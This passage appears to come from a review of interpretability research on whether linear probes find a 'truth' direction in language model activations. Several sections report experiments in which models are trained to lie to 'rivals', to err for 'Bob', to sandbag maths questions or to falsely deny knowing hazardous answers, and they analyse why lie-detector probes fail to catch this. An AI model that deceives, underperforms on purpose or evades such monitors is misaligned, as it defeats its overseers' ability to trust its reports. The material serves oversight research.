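Negation changes the wording of a task but barely changes its difficulty. Poulis and colleagues also varied the number of steps needed to judge a statement.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, with or without "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | "… Paris is in France and the city of Dortmund is in Germany." | Early to middle layers |
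| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: …" | Late layers, less clearly |
| One arithmetic operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late layers |
| Two or three operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | Late layers, less clearly |

Here a low score in an early layer does suggest that the model has not yet computed the answer, since even a probe trained on the same task fails there. The exception among the counting tasks, the one with only two cities, supports this. A model can check each of the two cities separately, as with "and", and truth becomes readable as early as it does for simple facts.

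Late layers raise a different problem. At layer 25, a probe trained and tested on counting over five cities had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained a linear signal that correlated with the correct answers. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on the same statements. The model may have a separate direction for the truth of counts, or the five-city probe may have learned some other feature that correlates with correct counts in this dataset. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such task-specific features.

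On the hardest tasks, even probes trained on the task itself did poorly, and the activations for true and false statements overlapped heavily. This could be a limit of linear truth directions or of the model, and Poulis and colleagues did not record whether the model could answer these questions. False equations were off by at most ten, so a rough estimate would often not have been enough to reject them. If the model can't tell whether an equation is correct, it has no judgment for a probe to detect.

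Transfer in the other direction is the best evidence for generality in their results. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations averaged 0.96 on the city tasks with one or two facts, including negated ones. An equation such as "37 + 15 = 52" contains no city, country or "not", so neither geographical association nor familiar wording can explain this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that not every model it tested had a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models did better, especially on negation.

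The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. Differently worded instructions gave very similar directions. The arithmetic probes transferred better with an instruction. On the city tasks, the probe trained on single operations reached 1.0 and the one trained on two operations reached 0.96. Asking for a judgement therefore seems to bring the directions for different tasks closer together, though the harder tasks remained difficult to probe.

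### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model may have a general truth direction even when probes transfer poorly between two tasks, a result often taken as evidence that it has none. The model may also have directions that work only in one domain, and a probe trained on one domain may learn a blend of these and the general direction, just as the probe in the polarity example blends truth with association.

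Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others but failed on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer after a user who claimed expertise said they preferred a different one. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie because it went against the request. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, although probes trained on each kind of lying scored above 0.95 on their own data.

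A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that domain-general directions exist. But a probe can also do well on every domain in its training data by adding up narrow features. Suppose city statements separate only along the horizontal axis and number comparisons only along the vertical one. The diagonal direction then classifies both perfectly, although the two features have nothing in common. Good performance on a domain left out of training is stronger evidence, because adding up narrow features is less likely to produce it. The joint probe also can't be tracking factual truth alone, because it has to place true statements on the "lie" side when the prompt asks for dishonesty.

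The evidence for narrow directions is more direct. Ying and colleagues removed four general directions from the activations, then trained new probes on one domain at a time. Each probe remained accurate on its own domain but fell towards chance on the others. Pushing activations along the narrow directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while pushing along the general one slightly lowered it. The activations evidently contain directions that separate true from false in a single domain, and these may affect the output more than the general direction does.

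Further training also changes how well truth directions generalize. In the version of the 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, probes for other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the answers changed to please a user, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues adjust the usual cosine similarity for how much the test data vary along each direction:

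adjusted similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted 56% of the variation in transfer, and the adjusted version predicted 98%. The close fit is not very surprising, because the adjusted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores follow those of a highly accurate probe will usually be accurate too. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100, so two probes could be almost perpendicular and still sort the statements alike, as CCS and PCA did on film reviews. Transfer tests are therefore better evidence of separate truth directions than angles are.

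### When context moves the representation

All these statements appeared alone or after a short instruction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) instead put an affirmed or negated premise before each statement and found that truth directions are sensitive to the premise. This sensitivity can be appropriate, because a premise can be a good reason to judge a statement differently. But the paper requires the verdicts to be consistent with one another. If they aren't, the probe has not revealed what the model judges to be true.

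Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far a background passage turns the representation. They instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without the passage, and recorded the activation just before the answer. Each statement's "truth vector" is the activation for the true completion minus that for the false one. The vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never coincided. In the LLaMA and Mistral models, the angle was smallest near layer 15. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it, and context generally made the vector longer.

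The measurement shows that context changes these activations, but not that the change is specific to truth. The vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and the reverse for a false one. Swapping the labels would flip the vector both with and without context, so the angle and the ratio of lengths would be the same even if every truth label in the data were wrong. Context may instead be changing how the models represent the instruction to support or refute. Adarsh and colleagues also steered the models along these vectors and reliably flipped their outputs, which is consistent with either interpretation.

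### Which pairs an unlabelled search needs

Most of the probes in this section were trained with truth labels, and some still learned association. The labels did rule out every property unrelated to truth in the training data, and they let researchers notice a reversal and add negated statements to correct it. An unlabelled search has neither safeguard. PCA on all four statements in the polarity example finds whichever property is stronger, so at a = 3 and g = 1 it sorts them by association.

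Contrast pairs can help isolate truth, depending on what differs between the two statements. Changing the country, from "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Peru", gives a difference of (2a, 2g), the same mix of association and truth that gave the labelled probe the wrong direction. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" gives a difference of (0, 2g), because both statements mention the same city and country and the association cancels. The word "not" could still separate the two statements, so CCS tries to remove its effect by subtracting each group's average.

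Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on pairs of this second kind, made from the scientific facts, the company statements and their negations.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output without "not" | Average output with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The losses are far below the 0.20 of a probe that always outputs 0.4, but accuracy is close to chance. In layers 56 and 60, the probe gave nearly every plain statement a value near 1 and nearly every negated one a value near 0, so it had learned to detect negation. In layer 52, it found another consistent split, also unrelated to truth. Subtracting averages failed here to hide the difference between the two groups, as early critics had warned it might.

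The reported probe was a small neural network rather than a linear one, which may have made it easier to separate plain statements from negated ones. For example, if plain statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups have the same average and the same spread along each axis, so the usual correction changes nothing. No straight line separates the groups, but a network can separate them by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results with other settings, so the type of probe may not fully explain the result.

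Like Farquhar and colleagues, they also argue that consistency is not enough to identify truth, no matter how well "not" is removed. A probe for "true and commonly believed" could be perfectly consistent and still label the negation of a true but unpopular statement as true.

Marks and Tegmark had much better results with CCS on pairs of city statements and their negations. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, CCS generalized about as well as probes trained with labels. CCS can therefore work on negation pairs, at least with simple statements and activations from the middle layers.

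Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each city statement together: with the right or wrong country, and with or without "not". Their eigenvector method, which uses no truth labels, found three perpendicular directions in the middle of Llama-2-7B. The first separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the country was right, regardless of "not", and the third detected "not". This reproduces the structure that Bürger and colleagues had found with labels. A person still has to build the four versions and recognize which direction is truth. The method ranks directions by strength, so truth would probably not come first in an early layer, where association is stronger.

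In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) instead check a CCS probe after fitting it. They take a harmless statement and a harmful counterpart, add "Yes" or "No" to each, and compare the probe's four outputs. Polar consistency is half the sum of two squared gaps, one between the outputs for "Yes" to the harmless statement and "No" to the harmful one, and the other between the remaining two outputs. It is given a negative sign if "Yes" and "No" favour different sides. The contradiction index is the product of the two "Yes" outputs plus the product of the two "No" outputs.

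| Probe's behaviour | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

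The measures detect a probe that accepts both statements, but they give the first two rows identical scores, so we still need labels to choose the correct side. They also test for a difference between harmful and harmless statements, which may not match the difference between true and false ones.

In some of the pairs, the two statements differ only by the word "not". If "not" always appeared on the safe side, a probe could get perfect scores by checking whether "Yes" goes with "not". As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". Scores got worse only in the models that had separated the two sides well. In those models, the probe was therefore not just detecting an extra word, but a probe that responded specifically to "not" would also have scored worse.

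## Truth or the expected answer: models taught to answer falsely

When a model answers a simple question correctly, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for and the one the model is about to output, so a probe that tracked any of the three would get the same score. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by training a model to answer falsely in some contexts and testing whether a probe still recovers the true answer there.

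### Models that err when they see "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned eight models, which they call "quirky", to judge addition equations. The models have 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt names either Alice, for whom the model must judge the equation correctly, or Bob, for whom it must judge as if the first digit of every sum were one higher. For Bob, "3 + 29 = 42" counts as true and "3 + 29 = 32" as false. The prompt doesn't give Bob's answer, so the model has to work it out, unlike in the experiment where the prompt stated Alice's opinion.

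A quarter of the equations are true only for Alice, a quarter are true only for Bob, and half are false for both. Without the last group, the model could give Alice's verdicts by checking for Bob's mistake and never learn to add. With these proportions, a probe that always followed Bob would have an AUROC of ⅓ against the true answers. Bob rejects every correct equation and two-thirds of the incorrect ones, so these would tie. He accepts the remaining third of the incorrect equations, so they would score higher than the correct ones. Ties count as half, which gives ½ × ⅔ = ⅓.

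As in EleutherAI's test of VINC-S, the probes were trained on Alice's easy examples and tested on Bob's hard ones. The shorter number has at most two digits in an easy equation and at least four in a hard one. This setup imitates the method's intended use, where people can check only easy answers and the model may be untruthful on the rest. An expanded version of the work covers twelve datasets, including facts about cities and the sentiment of reviews. It measures how much of the gap a probe recovers between the model's AUROC in Bob's contexts and its AUROC in Alice's.

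| Probe | Alice's easy to Bob's hard equations (AUROC) | Alice to Bob, expanded datasets (gap recovered) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled: logistic regression | 0.74 | 81% |
| Labelled: difference of averages | 0.81 | 76% |
| Labelled: logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 89% |
| CCS | 0.71 | 66% |
| PCA on contrast differences | 0.69 | 66% |
| CCS, fitted on all equations | 0.53 | – |
| PCA, fitted on all equations | 0.57 | – |

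For comparison, the models' own answers to Alice's hard equations had an AUROC of 0.89. So in contexts where the models gave Bob's answers, most of the probes still recovered much of what the models could compute.

How well CCS and PCA work depends heavily on the data used to fit them. They did nearly as well as most labelled probes when fitted only on Alice's easy equations, with labels used to choose the sign. But people can label easy equations, so an unsupervised method has no advantage there. When Mallen and Belrose fitted the two methods on equations of every difficulty from both characters, performance fell almost to 0.5, the level of random scores, even with Alice's labels used to choose the sign. The pooled data also vary in who is judging and how hard the equation is, and the methods probably picked up some of these differences instead of truth.

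In later layers, many labelled probes that were accurate on Alice's easy equations did worse than random on Bob's hard ones, because they followed his answers. When CCS and PCA predicted anything, it was nearly always the correct answer rather than Bob's. The contrast pairs are part of the reason, since a labelled probe fitted on the same pairs also followed Bob less. The activations for these pairs come from the answer token, which the fine-tuning did not cover, so Bob's answer may be represented more weakly there.

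Mallen and Belrose also reversed the test, training probes on Bob's verdicts in his contexts and applying them in Alice's contexts. In the middle layers, these probes still predicted Bob's verdicts, although the model was now giving Alice's. A direction can therefore be stable across contexts and still represent a systematic error. The model seems to compute both verdicts whichever name appears, and the training labels determine which one the probe detects. This may not extend to ordinary models, which have to represent far more than two characters. Mallen and Belrose think it implausible that any model represents every character's knowledge in every context.

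### Why truthful examples cannot identify a truth probe

Mallen and Belrose noted that a probe trained on Alice's examples could be detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes this ambiguity precise with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter consistently stands for 1.

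| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher fits a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only, the labels are identical to those for the prescribed answer. Fitting a "truth probe" and fitting a "prescribed-answer probe" are then the same calculation on the same data, and they produce the same direction. No number of ally trials can show which name is right, a situation Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

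The two names make opposite predictions about rival trials. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks trials labelled 1 against trials labelled 0. On rival trials, replacing the secret bit with the prescribed answer turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. Each pair that the probe ranked correctly is now ranked wrongly, and vice versa, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the secret bit

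If a probe fitted on ally trials scores 0.1 for truth on rival trials, it must score 0.9 for the prescribed answer, because the labels alone make the two scores sum to 1. Jayabahu confirmed this at 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but that check only tests the code.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals until it answered every rival falsely. Over three training runs, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged 0.006 for truth on rival trials in the final layer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label in both, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

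| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe (AUROC) | Probe fitted on both (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

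The last two models failed to learn the game. Each gave rivals the same value every time, which was false in about half the trials. Their ally-fitted probes still read the secret bit fairly well. One explanation is that a model that never computes the opposite of the bit has no flipped answer for the probe to detect. If so, the near-zero scores in the first three rows would come from the answer the model was preparing. Jayabahu's data can't separate this answer from the prescribed one, because the two are identical whenever the model plays perfectly.

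The ally-fitted probe also changed with depth. In the first Gemma run, it fell below chance at layer 26 of 42 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 on. Among the models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, whenever the probe reversed by the final layer, it had reached 1.000 in earlier ones. This resembles the quirky models, where labelled probes followed Bob mostly in later layers.

To read the secret bit in both contexts, the probe fitted on both must give a score that rises with the prescribed answer for allies and falls with it for rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role does both, so the probe can succeed only if the activations contain something more, such as the bit itself. But Jayabahu did not keep this probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the results do not establish that it reads the bit in both contexts.

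The two probes also differed in their training data. The first was trained on about 350 trials and the second on about 700, and only the second's trials included rivals. The experiment shows that the bit remains readable, but without a comparison at equal training size, it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. All the main results also come from one game with one-letter answers.

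The most serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may read a copy of the input rather than something the model computed. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit, for instance by applying a rule that compares the number of items in two queues. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, the probe fitted on both contexts stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence that the probe reads a computed result. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it did not reproduce the main case, in which the model always lies to rivals and a probe fitted on the ally context scores near zero.

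Jayabahu also tested whether the model uses these directions. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the direction fitted on both contexts made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the version only told to deceive, pushing along the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% on rival trials where the bit was 1, while the direction fitted on both contexts moved it only between 37% and 52%. The ally-fitted direction was the worse truth probe but had more influence on the output, as expected if it follows the answer the model is about to give. Because Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial, the result could also reflect a general bias towards answering 1.

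### Refitting the probe for each condition

Researchers who compare prompts, training stages or models often fit a new probe for each. If the scores differ, either the model's representation or the fitted probe may have changed. Jayabahu tested this by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and used it unchanged to score the other fourteen, then compared this with refitting the probe on ally trials under each instruction.

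On rival trials, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on identical activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes. The refitted scores alone would suggest that some wordings reversed the representation. A check on held-out ally trials could not have revealed the difference under this instruction, because both probes classified those trials perfectly.

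How often the model lied did not explain the spread in probe scores either. Two instructions made the model lie to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 under one and 0.080 under the other.

Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. When Jayabahu took directions fitted on the stated bit and applied them to the inferred bit, one fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Studies need to report both results, because a frozen probe can miss information that has moved and a refitted one can find a different property. Refitting does not always change the result. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a probe as a lie detector during training and found the same amount of undetected deception, within error, when the researchers refitted the probe on the trained models' activations.

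### Test models with checked beliefs

In Jayabahu's game, the experimenter knows the secret bit but not whether the model believes it. A model fine-tuned to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have only learned to say it. Cooney surveyed seven families of test models from earlier work on lie detection and found little evidence that most of them believed what they denied.

The new test models cover seven hidden behaviours, trained into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. To train each model, Cooney described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected responses with their written reasoning, had another model tidy them, and fine-tuned the model on the tidied responses without the system prompt.

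Two checks tested for belief. The first discarded any response whose written reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. The second gave the gender and maths models new tasks designed to depend on the belief without asking about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. The gender models behaved as intended in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%, because some tasks have good answers that do not depend on the belief.

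The table compares the detectors' results on these models with their results on the original Qwen models, which were prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
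| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes' balanced accuracy fell further than their AUROC because balanced accuracy also depends on a threshold, which Cooney set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Part of the failure therefore reflects poor calibration rather than lost information. Cooney also fitted the detectors separately for each test model, so the scores being compared come from different probes as well as different models.

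To isolate the effect of training, Cooney used a system prompt to give the original models the gender behaviour. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted models, so fine-tuning is a plausible cause of its lower accuracy on the trained ones. The other two detectors were near chance even without fine-tuning, so their difficulty was with the behaviour itself.

Perfect aliasing may explain the failure of the first probe. It learns from pairs in which one instruction asks for honesty and the other for deception, so it could detect the instruction instead of the lie. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree:

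agreement = ½[(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one]

With rates of 0 and 1, the two labels agree on every example, so the data cannot distinguish them. One Llama model in the game had rates of 0.12 and 0.69, which make the labels agree 78% of the time. Jayabahu also gave models prewritten responses that stated no value and so contained no lies. Probes still distinguished the two instructions almost perfectly when the test data shared wordings and trials with the training data. Such a probe would do well on Cooney's prompted lies, where honest and lying answers come with different instructions. It would fail on the gender behaviour, prompted or trained, because the model gives its honest and dishonest answers under the same conditions.

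The training data for the "did you lie?" probe separate at least two things it could have learned to detect, whether the model lied and whether it answers "yes" or "no". Some prompts told the model to lie and then confess, and others told it to lie and then deny it. A lie could therefore be followed by either answer, so the probe could not succeed just by reading the answer. This may be why it held up best, although it differs from the other detectors in several ways.

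A language model that read the full transcript, including the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours this method, because the first check kept only responses whose reasoning showed the model's belief. Any check that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so it keeps only lies that at least one method can detect. The reasoning may also not reflect what drives the answer, because the models had learned to write it from training transcripts.

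### Lies and honest answers with the same words

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. The researchers then kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer."

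Some directions came from having models play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations, which requires no labelled lies. When lies and honest replies were worded identically, the three main directions of this kind did no better than the range of random directions in Llama and Qwen. They had mostly been tracking the wording of a denial. Another direction came from contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, with the same denial written in after each. It separated lies from honest replies clearly in two of the four models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. Using identical replies controls only for wording, because the lies and honest replies still answered different questions.

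### Correct answers that the model rejects

A model can be wrong about what is true without lying. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied ordinary mistakes of this kind. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, trying each question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The useful cases are the correct answers that the model confidently rejected and the wrong ones that it confidently endorsed.

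Lu computed the direction from the average activation for wrong answers to the average for right answers in one subject and tested it in the other, using activations from before the model judged its answer. A direction for correctness should score correct answers the model rejected higher than wrong answers it endorsed. In all eight tests, the endorsed wrong answers more often scored higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed ranking. Although the labels recorded only correctness, the direction followed the model's judgement because the two usually agree in the training data.

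This would help someone learn what the model believes, but not catch its mistakes. Lu kept only confident judgements, so the results do not show how often the two diverge in ordinary use.

Lu then used the conflicting cases to estimate one direction for correctness and another for the model's judgement. The judgement direction transferred between subjects with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored below chance for correctness, with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, so it also ranked the conflicting answers more by judgement. Researchers need cases where two properties disagree to tell them apart, but having those cases does not guarantee a general direction for the property they want. If a model is confidently wrong about an answer, its activations may contain nothing general that identifies the right one.

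Adding such cases is not enough for an unlabelled search. In Jayabahu's game, exactly one of the answers 0 and 1 is true and exactly one is prescribed, so both properties can satisfy the CCS loss on every trial. To choose between the two properties, someone has to know the true answer for at least some rival trials. If nobody has yet caught a model lying, a monitor for that model has no labelled examples of its lies. Models that give censored answers offer some cases where people already know the truth and did not have to plant the lie. Three such models scored below 30% for honesty in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026).

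## What further evidence would make a separable pattern count as a concept

Suppose a direction has passed the tests described so far by beating the baselines, working on negated sentences, and tracking the true answer even when the model gives a false one. Whether it then counts as a concept of truth depends on the standard we apply. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for what they call belief-like representations. Such a representation is a mechanism by which the model internally labels a sentence as true or false, then uses that label, along with other information, to compute its output.

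### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Accuracy requires the decoded values to match the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. If a probe gives only yes or no, researchers can count its correct answers. If it gives probabilities, they need a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier rule gives a score of 1 − (1 − x)² for assigning probability x to a statement that turns out true, and 1 − x² if it turns out false. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true has an expected score of 0.79 if they report 0.7 and 0.70 if they report 1. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing questions the model cannot know, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A good probe should give probabilities near 0.5 on these questions, although CCS training pushes its outputs away from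 0.5.

For practical reasons, Herrmann and Levinstein judge a model's beliefs by their accuracy rather than by whether they are reasonable given its training data. A model trained on lies could reasonably believe them, but reasonableness is much harder to test, and true beliefs are what would explain why a model performs well. However, accuracy alone cannot identify truth, because researchers can only test accuracy on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. They cannot test it on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", for example, although people would like to know whether a model believes such claims.

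Coherence requires the decoded values to fit together. Paraphrases should get the same value, and probabilities should obey the laws of probability. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", its value for the two joined by "and" has to lie between 0.7 and 0.8. The probe must also work on such combinations, a requirement Herrmann and Levinstein call richness. These checks don't require knowing which statements are true, so coherence alone cannot identify truth. The claims a consistent novel makes are coherent too, even when they are false.

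Uniformity requires the same decoding rule to work in every domain. A direction whose two ends swap meanings between cities and chemistry fails. To measure uniformity, researchers can fit a probe on some domains, freeze it and test it on the rest. This criterion matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check, because it is the reason to trust the probe there. However, the wrong property can easily satisfy it, since a direction for the language a text is written in may work equally well whatever the text is about.

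Use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would rely on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence of use.

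Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses a grammatical feature. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely as the next word and "are" less likely. Beliefs don't allow such a simple prediction, because their effect depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write opposite things. A direction can also affect the output without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark computed one such direction from likely and unlikely text.

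All four criteria come in degrees, and even people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully a representation meets the criteria, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. They set no threshold, so a study should report how far a direction meets each criterion rather than conclude that the model has or lacks the concept. They also leave open whether beliefs must stay stable over a conversation.

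Meeting all the criteria would not show that a representation encodes the model's own view, because a representation of what a well-informed person would say could also be accurate, coherent, uniform and used.

### Four ways the evidence can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways a finding about a network can go wrong, and all four occur in research on truth directions.

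| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | CCS accuracy on SNLI ranged from 49% to 90%, depending on the random start | Repeat the search and report the spread |
| Poor fit | Probes did badly on multi-step arithmetic even when trained on it | Try other kinds of probe, and check that the model knows the answers |
| Several explanations fit equally well | In the game with allies and rivals, ally trials give the same probe for the secret bit and the prescribed answer | Find cases or interventions on which the explanations disagree |
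| The measurement does not match the claim | A study reports a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the property | State the claim first, then measure that |

The paper treats the third failure as the most fundamental. More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but cannot distinguish between explanations that agree on all such data. Until a researcher finds a test that does, they can honestly report only the full list of explanations that still fit. If one of these explanations is exactly right, further tests can only shorten the list. Asking a narrower question means using fewer tests, which can only lengthen the list, so it cannot make the finding more definite.

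### Testing use by changing activations

Marks and Tegmark began their test of use by finding where LLaMA-2-13B holds information that affects its verdict. They gave it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt that named Toronto instead, making the statement true. The verdict changed noticeably when the replaced activation was at the city's name, at the statement's last word or full stop, or at the end of the prompt. The activations at the end of the prompt already translate directly into words such as "TRUE". The researchers then intervened at the last word and full stop, where the model could have a summary of the whole statement but has not yet been asked for a verdict.

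They shifted these activations along each probe's direction and calculated

effect = (shifted − false) / (true − false)

Each term is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Suppose true statements average 0.8, false ones −0.6, and false ones after the shift 0.1. The shift has then raised the false statements' average by 0.7, half the 1.4 gap between false and true, so the effect is 0.5. A reverse test pushed true statements towards "false". All the statements were Spanish–English translations, and none of the directions below were derived from such statements.

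| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
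| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the CCS direction from number comparisons classified the translations with over 95% accuracy but moved the verdict by only 8% of the distance one way and 17% the other. In the larger model, all the truth directions had large effects, so the choice of method mattered less.

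Testing whether a direction can make the model treat false statements as true, and true statements as false, helps to distinguish the direction for likely text from the truth directions. In the larger model, the likely-text direction had a much larger effect in the first test (0.68) than in the second (0.27), while every truth direction did at least as well in the second as in the first. But in the smaller model, the likely-text direction had larger effects than several truth directions, so no simple cut-off on effect size would have excluded it.

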